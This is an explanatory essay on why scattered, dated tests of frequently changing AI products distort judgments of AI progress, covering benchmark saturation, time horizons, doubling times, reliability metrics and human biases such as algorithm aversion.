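# Judging AI progress from occasional tests of systems that keep changing

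## What changes in an AI system, and what a test of it measures

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. People find out how good these systems are by trying them. A researcher might run a set of problems and publish the score, while an office worker might ask for help with a letter and remember how it went. Each trial tests a particular version on a particular day, and companies often replace or alter those versions within weeks. Anyone judging AI progress therefore has to work from scattered observations made on particular dates, and their conclusions depend heavily on what was tested each time.

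Suppose a tenant asks a free chatbot in December 2025 for court rulings on landlords who keep deposits. It lists four, one of which does not exist. The tenant decides that AI makes things up and is useless for legal questions, and still tells friends so in December 2026. The tenant was right about the error, but "AI" in that conclusion could mean the model that wrote the answer, the settings it ran under, the app on the tenant's phone, or the best AI anyone could have used that month. These can change by very different amounts over a year.

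### Snapshot, configuration, product and frontier

The core of a chatbot is a model, a very large set of numbers that a company produces by training on text and other data. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with a version name and a date. Snapshots do not improve over time, so the one that invented the tenant's ruling, if run under the same settings, is as likely to invent a ruling now as it was then.

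The configuration is everything besides the model that shapes a result: the reasoning effort the system spends before it answers, its tools, web search, the instructions it receives, the software around it and the number of attempts it gets. In the tenant's case, web search may have mattered more than the model, since a chatbot that looks up a ruling relies less on recall. More reasoning effort does not always improve results. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on a test of visual reasoning at the second-highest of its four effort levels and 28.0% at the highest. The surrounding software matters too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran five models on the same tasks in two testing programs and reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)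 that two of the models did significantly better in one program than in the other.

A product is the app or service that people use, and it combines one or more snapshots with a configuration. One product name can cover models of very different ability. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the service. When asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), voice mode gave April 2024. Willison also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that voice mode would fumble very simple questions while OpenAI's top paid coding model could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base. Someone who had used only one of the two could have described it accurately and still had a poor idea of what OpenAI's models could do.

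The frontier is the most capable set of systems publicly available on a given date. Requiring public availability changes the date a system joins the frontier by weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely followed index on 28 October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but only selected users had access to it then, so it was not yet part of the frontier. Most people use systems well below the frontier. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who gives many talks on AI, remarked that nearly everyone in his audiences had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one had used GPT-4, then the best model OpenAI sold (reported in Willison, 2023).

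### How a system changes

The most visible change is a new model. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google released four in seven weeks: Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

The pace of change is uneven and differs between tiers of the same model family. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google kept updating Flash, its small and fast tier, while a flagship promised for June had still not appeared. Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records that it scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against 30 for the previous model of its class. The newest Flash model already scored 41 by then, 11 points more than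 the old flagship. Someone who followed only the flagship would have seen no movement for seven months and then a jump of 23 points. They would also have picked the weaker model for part of the summer if they had assumed that the bigger one was better.

Defaults and tiers change as well. In the Gemini app, Neon replaced Argon, so a subscriber who changed no settings could be using a different model from one week to the next. A model's published score also may not come from its default setting. Constantin lists Neon's default effort level as "high", but the model's published score of 61 on the Intelligence Index comes from the next level up, "xhigh". At the default level, Neon scored 60, the same as Carbon. The one-point difference is trivial here, but it could be larger for the next model or on another test.

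A company can also change a system without changing the snapshot. It can add a search tool, let the model run code, or rewrite the standing instructions that precede every user's message. For long tasks, surrounding software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks before it begins measuring, according to its standing results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

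The least visible changes are in how a company serves a model, meaning the hardware and code that turn the stored numbers into replies. An operator may round the numbers to save memory, or cap the length of answers, without changing the version name. Several firms may offer the same downloadable model, and some run it better than others. For such models, METR has to look for a provider with "stable, correct inference" before it can start testing.

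### What the basic terms mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different systems can be compared on the same questions. The comparison becomes less useful as the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives typical figures for two of the three tests that Artificial Analysis retired from its index: leading models had reached about 90% on a broad examination of knowledge and about 97% on a mathematics competition. Even a perfect later system could gain only about three points on the mathematics test, so someone who kept relying on it would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. Nor does a score of 97% establish mastery of mathematics, because the questions may have been in the training data. Stanford HAI's *AI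 Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months.

Benchmarks also have versions. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 62 on its index of coding agents. In its article of 18 November, the same two models, at the same effort levels, scored 55 and 58. The equal drop of four points in three weeks suggests that the firm had revised the index, though a change in the coding software around both models could also explain it. Neon scored 59 in November. Comparing that with Carbon's October score would show no improvement, but the November scores put Neon four points ahead of Carbon.

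A hallucination is a false statement that a system presents as fact, like the tenant's fourth ruling. An abstention is a reply in which the system says it does not know or declines to answer. A system can make fewer false statements by learning more or merely by abstaining more often. Even very capable models can hallucinate. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* faults a model that was among the strongest of its day for answering wrongly when it could have abstained. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's gain to fewer hallucinations, so a higher score on a general index may partly reflect fewer false answers rather than a new skill.

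The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from skilled people's times on the same tasks. It measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long a system can work alone. A system that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person would. Doubling time is how long a measured quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The tenant cannot assume these horizons apply to legal research, however, because METR expects horizons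 to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

### Best, typical and every-time performance

The same system gives different answers to the same request because software usually picks each next word with some randomness. A single trial samples only one of the possible answers, so researchers repeat each task and report up to three figures: the share of tasks the system gets right at least once (its best performance), the average share of attempts that succeed (its typical performance), and the share of tasks it gets right on all *k* attempts (its every-time success).

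*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and the chance of three successes is 0.7³, or 34.3%. An advertiser could quote 97% and a critic 34% from the same test.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time has to be measured. For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues built 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and gave 18 models 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether each attempt had changed the right records and no others. Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, succeeded on 57.37% of attempts, and solved 17.60% of the tasks all 20 times.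 The difference between the first and last figures is the share of tasks, about three in four, on which Kimi-K3 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a user who tried one of them once could have concluded either that the model could do it or that it couldn't.

The choice of figure also changes how far apart two models look. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led on typical performance with 66.50%, nine points above Kimi-K3. On all-20 success it reached 47.53%, a lead of thirty points. The number of attempts, *k*, matters as well. Even with three attempts per task, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that scores for succeeding every time were a half to a third of those for succeeding at least once.

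An average success rate near 50% can hide very different patterns. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who learns which tasks GPT-5 always completes can rely on it for those, which the 50% average alone would not suggest.

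Progress may look slower by the stricter standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports only small gains in reliability across 15 models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose clearly. Some of that lag may come from how the paper defines reliability. One of its twelve measures scores consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always fails scores 1 and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0, so a model can become much more useful while its consistency score falls. Measuring whether a model succeeds every time avoids this problem, because a model that always fails scores 0.

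### How good, how much better, how fast

Judging progress involves three separate questions, each needing different evidence: how good a system is now, how much it has improved, and how fast it is changing. One recent test can provide evidence of present ability. Measuring improvement requires two tests on comparable tasks and configurations, and measuring its speed also requires their dates. Showing that progress is speeding up or slowing down requires at least three dated results, and in practice many more.

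In December 2025, the tenant judged, on thin evidence, how good one product was that day. Repeating that verdict in December 2026 also implies that nothing has improved since, and the tenant has no evidence for that. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by treating a 23-point jump as proof that the new model's legal citations are safe to use. The jump measures improvement over an older model, and the new one could still invent rulings.

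Even two good tests may not show how much a system has improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI benchmarks can rank models but lack a unit of constant size, like the degree Celsius. A step from 50% to 60% on a test may be a larger or smaller advance than a step from 80% to 90%. This seems right for percentage scores. Time horizons are less affected because hours are a constant unit, but the result still depends on which tasks METR times. When METR enlarged and revised its task set in January 2026, its new estimates for individual models generally stayed within the old margins of error. But METR reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the older models' estimates moved down and the newer ones' moved up.

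The speed of change also differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on another test that had little early data. Computers can check programs and sums, so this work suits training by trial and error. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

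## Working out how infrequent testing distorts the trend

The dates of the tests can make a system's progress look slow, sudden or finished, even if its abilities grow at a steady rate, every test is good, and we ignore the chance variation from asking only a few questions. Anyone can calculate the size of this distortion with simple arithmetic.

### How far an old result falls behind

If an ability doubles every *d* months, then *a* months after a test it is 2^(*a*/*d*) times the measured level. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons. At that rate, a six-month-old result understates the current level by a factor of about 3.2, and a year-old result by about 10. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, a year-old result is too low by a factor of only 3.3.

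This correction applies to the frontier and to products whose makers keep replacing the underlying model. If someone's app still runs the snapshot they tried two years ago, their old result needs no correction.

If someone tests every *D* months, the latest result ages from zero to *D* months between tests, so on average it is *D*/2 months old. The factors below show how far the result falls short at that average age and, in brackets, just before the next test.

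| Interval between tests | Average age of latest result | Shortfall if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Shortfall if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.1 (1.2) | 1.05 (1.1) |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 1.3 (1.8) | 1.2 (1.3) |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.8 (3.2) | 1.3 (1.8) |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3.2 (10) | 1.8 (3.3) |

Two real results give some idea of how rough the correction is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR put its time horizon at 320 minutes. Multiplying by 10 to account for a year of progress gives about 53 hours. In November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The corrected figure is about twice that, and the uncorrected one is about a fifth of it. Part of the gap may come from the change of tasks, which makes the two horizons hard to compare.

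The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by up to 10%, the correction factor for a year-old result is between about 8 and 13.

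Two successive releases are a poor basis for estimating a doubling time, because growth over a few months can differ greatly from the average and individual measurements can be imprecise. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The formula would have given about eight hours for the new model. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was compatible with both eight hours and much faster growth. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it again comes from different tasks.

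### Steady growth on a fixed task

Many people judge AI by whether it can do a particular task. For example, the task might need eight hours of skilled human work, and the system's 50% time horizon might start at one hour and double every 3.6 months. The system's chance of success depends on how far its horizon is from eight hours. Statisticians usually express this chance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zero means an even chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

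Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of success rise by 1 with each doubling of the horizon. Eight hours is three doublings away from one hour, so the log-odds start at −3, a success rate of about 5%. After *m* months they are *m*/3.6 − 3.

| Month | Time horizon | Success on the eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 6 | 3.2 hours | 21% |
| 12 | 10 hours | 58% |
| 18 | 32 hours | 88% |
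| 24 | 102 hours | 98% |

The horizon grows by the same factor in every row, but the success rate gains 16 points in the first half-year, then 37, 30 and 10. This looks like slow progress, followed by rapid progress and then a slowdown.

Someone who tests once a year sees only three points on this curve, and the month they start determines which three. In the next table, month −9 means nine months before month 0.

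| Months tested | Success rates found | What the tester would probably report |
|---|---|---|
| −9, 3, 15 | 0.4%, 10%, 76% | Progress is taking off |
| 0, 12, 24 | 5%, 58%, 98% | Large gains in both years |
| 6, 18, 30 | 21%, 88%, 99.5% | A leap, then a marked slowdown |
| 9, 21, 33 | 38%, 94%, 99.8% | Progress has almost stopped |

The first and last testers each gave the same series of systems the same task once a year. Their reports contradict each other only because the testers started 18 months apart.

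The size of this effect depends on the slope, and a slope of 1 is too steep for averages over many tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, or about 0.4 log-odds per doubling. With that slope, the five success rates become 23, 37, 53, 69 and 81%. The leap almost disappears, because each half-year now adds 12 to 16 points.

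In ordinary office work, success may fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept, without edits, answers from 41 models to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. The log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in task length, or about 0.08 per doubling. The same calculation on METR's data gave a fall of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as steep. The paper calls sudden gains on a narrow band of tasks "crashing waves" and broad, gradual gains "rising tides", and concludes that progress on job tasks is mostly the second kind. Each task had to fit in a single prompt, with no files to open or software to operate, so the flat slope may not apply to agents.

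The curve for a single task may be much steeper than the average curve across many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same system at the same task in METR's data. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success on each attempt depended only on the task's length. Someone who keeps retrying one task is therefore likely to see every attempt fail until some release, and nearly every attempt succeed after it. A large and varied set of tasks smooths this out, because systems start to succeed at different tasks on different dates.

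Researchers have had a similar argument about model size, because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once models grew large enough. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring caused these jumps, while the probability that a model gave to the right words improved smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that applying a pass mark to a gradually changing score can make the change look sudden. It adds that an average can also look stagnant while performance on easy questions stops improving and performance on hard ones catches up.

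Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and still found a sudden improvement once the model's training error fell below a certain point. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a statistical study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The study covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. Results differ, so a jump from fail to pass is weak evidence of a jump in ability, though it is stronger evidence if the jump also appears when partly correct answers earn partial credit.

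### When an ability arrived

Suppose a chatbot fails to complete a tax form in January and completes it correctly in September, and nobody tries in between. The chatbot gained the ability at some point in those eight months, but the two tests cannot narrow down when. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means they know that a value lies between two bounds but not exactly what it is.

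People tend to date the ability to September, when they first saw it. If it was equally likely to appear at any moment in the eight months since the previous test, that date is four months too late on average. With yearly tests, the average delay is six months. The delay matters when progress is fast, since a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 4.7-fold in eight months.

Infrequent testing also makes claims about which chatbot gained an ability first less reliable. If a rival chatbot failed in March and passed in June, it will seem to have gained the ability three months before the first chatbot, but the first chatbot could have had it since February. The order is certain only if the periods between each chatbot's last failure and first pass don't overlap.

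A series of tests can also set only an earliest or only a latest possible date for when an ability arrived. A pass on the first test sets only the latest. The tenant never tried again after December 2025, so only the earliest is known. Reliable citations might have arrived in January 2026 or in November, or they might not have arrived yet.

Release dates can narrow the interval in which an ability appeared. If the company released only two new snapshots between January and September and changed nothing else, the ability arrived with one of them. A tester can go back and test both, but only until the company stops offering them. When METR moved to its enlarged task set, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

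### Dips between tests, and dates chosen for a reason

An interval of this kind is based on the assumption that a system keeps any ability it gains. But a company could change its chatbot in March, cutting success on some kind of task from 70% to 50%, and repair it in April. Someone who tested it only in January and July would find 70% both times, see no sign of the drop, and report a steady system.

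A dip that lasts one month has about a one in three chance of falling on a quarterly test and a one in twelve chance of falling on a yearly one. If twelve people test the chatbot once a year, each in a different month, eleven will miss the dip. The twelfth will find 50% and may quote that score for a year, eleven months longer than it was true. The average of all twelve results, 68.3%, matches the chatbot's true average for the year, but anyone relying on a single tester sees only one of those results. Brief improvements are just as easy to miss, such as when a company gives free users a stronger model for a month.

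These odds assume that test dates have nothing to do with how the system is doing, but people often test because something has happened, such as a launch. Say a company releases a model on the first day of January, May and September, and each release doubles the time horizon, so that the true doubling time is four months. A reviewer who tests on 31 December and again on 2 September catches all three releases in eight months, and calculates a doubling time of 2.7 months. If the first test is instead two days later, on 2 January, and the second is two days earlier, on 31 August, the reviewer catches only the May release and calculates a doubling time of eight months, three times as long.

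Testing just after every launch avoids that error, because each interval then contains exactly one release. But it measures each model only when it is new. If the company later gives the model less time to reason or restricts its tools, the series still shows the launch-day score. Launch tests therefore tend to overrate what people are using a few months later.

Viral failures bias the choice of test dates the other way. Suppose a chatbot's success rate drifts between 60% in bad months and 80% in good ones, with no trend. Embarrassing mistakes are more common in bad months, so people who test after seeing one on social media will tend to find a rate nearer 60%, which understates the chatbot's usual performance. When they try again on an ordinary day, they find about 70% and report a ten-point improvement, even though there is no upward trend.

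### One large step or eight small ones

A tenfold gain in a year can come from one release that is ten times better than the last, or from eight releases that are each a third better than the one before, since 1.33⁸ is about 10. Anyone who compares each new model only with its predecessor will find the year with eight releases far less impressive, though the total gain is the same.

Six of the models released in 2025 that METR measured under its original task set had time horizons, in order of release, of 56, 94, 109, 138, 173 and 289 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.2 from first to last, but no single step was larger than a factor of 1.7. The step to GPT-5, whose launch disappointed many people, was one of the smaller ones at 1.3. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days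 in 2024 to about 135, even though the year had brought no very large jumps.

Small steps are also harder to measure. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models in that series all overlap, so a cautious reader could have dismissed every step as noise. But the intervals for the first and last models, 28 to 94 minutes and 110 to 1,268 minutes, don't overlap. Comparing a new model with the best one from a year earlier, as well as with its predecessor, helps avoid this mistake. It also helps when a step looks large. The 23-point jump in Google's flagship Gemini, for example, came after a seven-month wait, so it averaged about three points a month.

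### Where steady doubling fails

Except for the intervals and the dips, these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but it has changed. METR found a doubling time of seven months over the whole period from 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. It may have shortened again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) gives the central estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

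When the pace changes partway, total growth is the sum of the doublings from each stretch. Six months at a doubling time of four months and six more at two months make 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 doublings, a factor of about 23. A doubling time of four months throughout would give a factor of 8.

The curve may also not be exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results, including one that keeps accelerating and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. But their predictions differ widely. The steady exponential reaches a time horizon of 125 years in mid-2032, while the accelerating curve reaches it in late 2029. This is a serious problem for forecasts, but a smaller one for updating a result by a few months when newer measurements are available to estimate the rate of growth.

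Equal multiples of the time horizon, the length of task a model can do at a given success rate, may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months. It doubled more than five times over the roughly 15 months of the study, yet success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70%. This is because length hardly affected success on these tasks, so a small improvement extended the horizon greatly. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress in success rates. By that measure, a year-old result on such tasks would be about 8 to 10 points too low, a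 much more modest correction than a factor of ten.

In law, the tenant's field, the same study found no clear relationship between task length and success, so a time horizon and its doubling time mean little there.

Some abilities have barely begun to grow. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The age formula can't produce a useful estimate from this result, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. But the result doesn't show that useful designs are far off. In the eight-hour example, a tester at month −9 would have found almost nothing but failures two years before success became routine.

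Some abilities also decline, for instance when a company removes a tool or makes a chatbot refuse more questions. An old result then overstates what the current system can do, and multiplying it by a growth factor makes the error worse.

| Distortion | Direction of the error | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the result | Underrates a growing ability and overrates a falling one | Newer versions have come out since the test date |
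| Threshold on a fixed task | Hides progress near 0% and 100% and exaggerates it in between | Scores close to either end, with one large change between them |
| Arrival date | Dates the ability too late | A long gap between the last failure and the first pass |
| Missed dip | Usually hides a decline; a test during the dip makes it look lasting | Product changes between distant tests, or one low score among high ones |
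| Chosen test dates | Launches tend to flatter later use; viral failures underrate the level, then exaggerate the recovery | Test dates that follow launches or news stories |
| Step size | Underrates progress that comes in many small releases | Comparisons only with the previous version |

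## Checking what a personal impression of AI rests on

Most people judge AI from a handful of chats they remember, a friend's story and perhaps a video of a chatbot failing, rather than from dated scores. Their impressions go out of date, as test results do, but also depend on what they expected, which moments stuck in their memory and whether anyone checked the answers. Such influences can make AI seem better or worse than it is.

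### Different versions and different work

In April 2026, Karpathy suggested why people who use AI disagree so sharply about it. Many had tried a free version during the previous year and kept the opinion they formed then. Even people who paid for the best models could see little change if they mostly used them for searching, writing and advice, because the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research.

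Karpathy, quoted by Willison, gave two reasons for this second gap. One is that computers can check programs far more easily than writing, which fits Epoch AI's finding about where progress had accelerated. The other is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies concentrate on it. Karpathy relied on posts seen online, not a survey.

Someone who uses the newest model every week to write emails may be right that AI has hardly improved at that task, while a programmer with the same subscription may be right that it has changed enormously for programming. They go wrong only if they conclude from this that AI as a whole has stalled or leapt ahead.

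Mollick had described an earlier version of the first gap in December 2023, when free users of ChatGPT got a much weaker model than GPT-4. In the passage that Willison quoted, Mollick suspected that most people were indifferent to AI, while a minority was excited, because the "bad" model was the one given away. That particular divide no longer exists. OpenAI has since changed what free users get several times, so knowing that someone used the free version now tells us little unless we also know when they used it.

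### How much one failure counts

People can quickly lose confidence in a machine once they see it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In the first study, 361 people predicted from application data how well business-school students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. The model was more accurate, yet people who had watched it were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, and rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 3. Participants' own errors were larger, but seeing them did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

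Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. This group was still among the least likely to choose the model. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Those models produced numerical forecasts, which are nearly always off by some amount. The result might not apply to chatbots, which often give entirely correct answers. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, included a language model in one of their four experiments. People relied on it less after a blatant mistake, one that even a person with little expertise confidently recognises, than after a mistake that was equally wrong but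 harder to spot. Blatant mistakes made them avoid other people in much the same way, so at least part of this reaction is not specific to machines.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the reaction disappeared as the AI errors shown to participants got smaller. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, 2025) found, in two studies with 1,199 people, that participants judged algorithms more harshly than humans for the same mistake when they had been told that humans usually make such decisions. Most people probably think of legal research as work that humans usually do.

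The mistakes that spread online also tend to be easy to spot. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word, but an invented court ruling looks real until someone searches for it. Viral failures are therefore a poor guide to which errors are common or serious.

One experiment gives a reason not to make too much of vivid failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids slightly more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was not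 significant.

If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates it had shown, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the rate. By that measure, participants undervalued the most reliable tool by 18 cents and the least reliable by only 4, so they reacted too weakly to the number of errors. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's reliability.

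A failure can also distort opinion because people who give up see no further results. Suppose a chatbot does some task correctly 70% of the time and a hundred people each try it once. Thirty see it fail, conclude that it can't do the task and never try again. The other seventy keep using it and learn the true rate. The average estimate of its success rate is then 49%. If an update raises the true rate to 90%, the average estimate rises only to 63%, because the thirty, like the tenant, never see the improvement.

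### Guessing from one task to another

Nobody can try a chatbot on everything, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on other questions. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

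For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When the questions seemed related, wrong answers affected people's expectations more than right ones did. A program trained on their responses predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would barely affect it.

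This way of guessing works fairly well for people, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus, but it works less well for language models. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic sum. It also worked out which positions some footballers had swapped into but got an almost identical question wrong. People who saw the correct answers became more confident that the model would get the other questions right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

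Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well people's expectations matched the real performance of eight models. For people willing to use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, the match was best for GPT-4, the most capable model. For people who insisted on 99% confidence, it was worst for GPT-4, at 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap was small, since the best model scored 0.392, and all eight models are now several years old. The result is a reason to watch for overconfidence in capable models, but it can't show how much there is today.

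The tenant made the same kind of guess in concluding from one invented ruling that the chatbot was "useless for legal questions". Recalling a ruling is a different task from explaining a clause pasted into the chat, so failing at the first is weak evidence about the second. A neighbour who trusts the chatbot's citations because it explained a lease clearly makes the same mistake in the other direction.

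### GPT-5 and rising expectations

People also get used to what AI can do. METR (2026) quotes a programmer who said that doing too much work without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone whose expectations rise as fast as the system improves will notice no progress.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is an example. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and many people had expected a successor about a year later. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists what OpenAI released in the meantime: GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. It also described an industry-wide shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that the story of AI hitting a wall was wrong and owed much to people's expectations.

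In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The releases were about 33 and 29 months apart, so in both periods the horizon doubled a little more often than every seven months. Epoch AI cautions that there is no single objective measure of long-term progress and that its wider comparison depends on which benchmarks it chose. Few tests can compare all three models directly, because GPT-3 scored so poorly on recent tests and GPT-5 so well on old ones.

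Far fewer people noticed the second gain as a leap, because most of it had already arrived in the releases in between. GPT-5 was only a small step beyond the best model before it. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model roughly level with its rivals on difficult science questions and in line with the trend in advanced mathematics. The article's subtitle calls the release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Someone who had used only ChatGPT's older free model could get several releases' worth of progress in a day.

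Many first impressions also came from a faulty configuration. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT 5* explains that GPT-5 combined a quick model, an improved version of GPT-4o, with a slower one that reasoned step by step. ChatGPT chose between them based on the user's request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the software making this choice failed at launch, and that OpenAI gave paying users their older models back. A user who got a silly answer that day may have been judging the quick model without knowing it.

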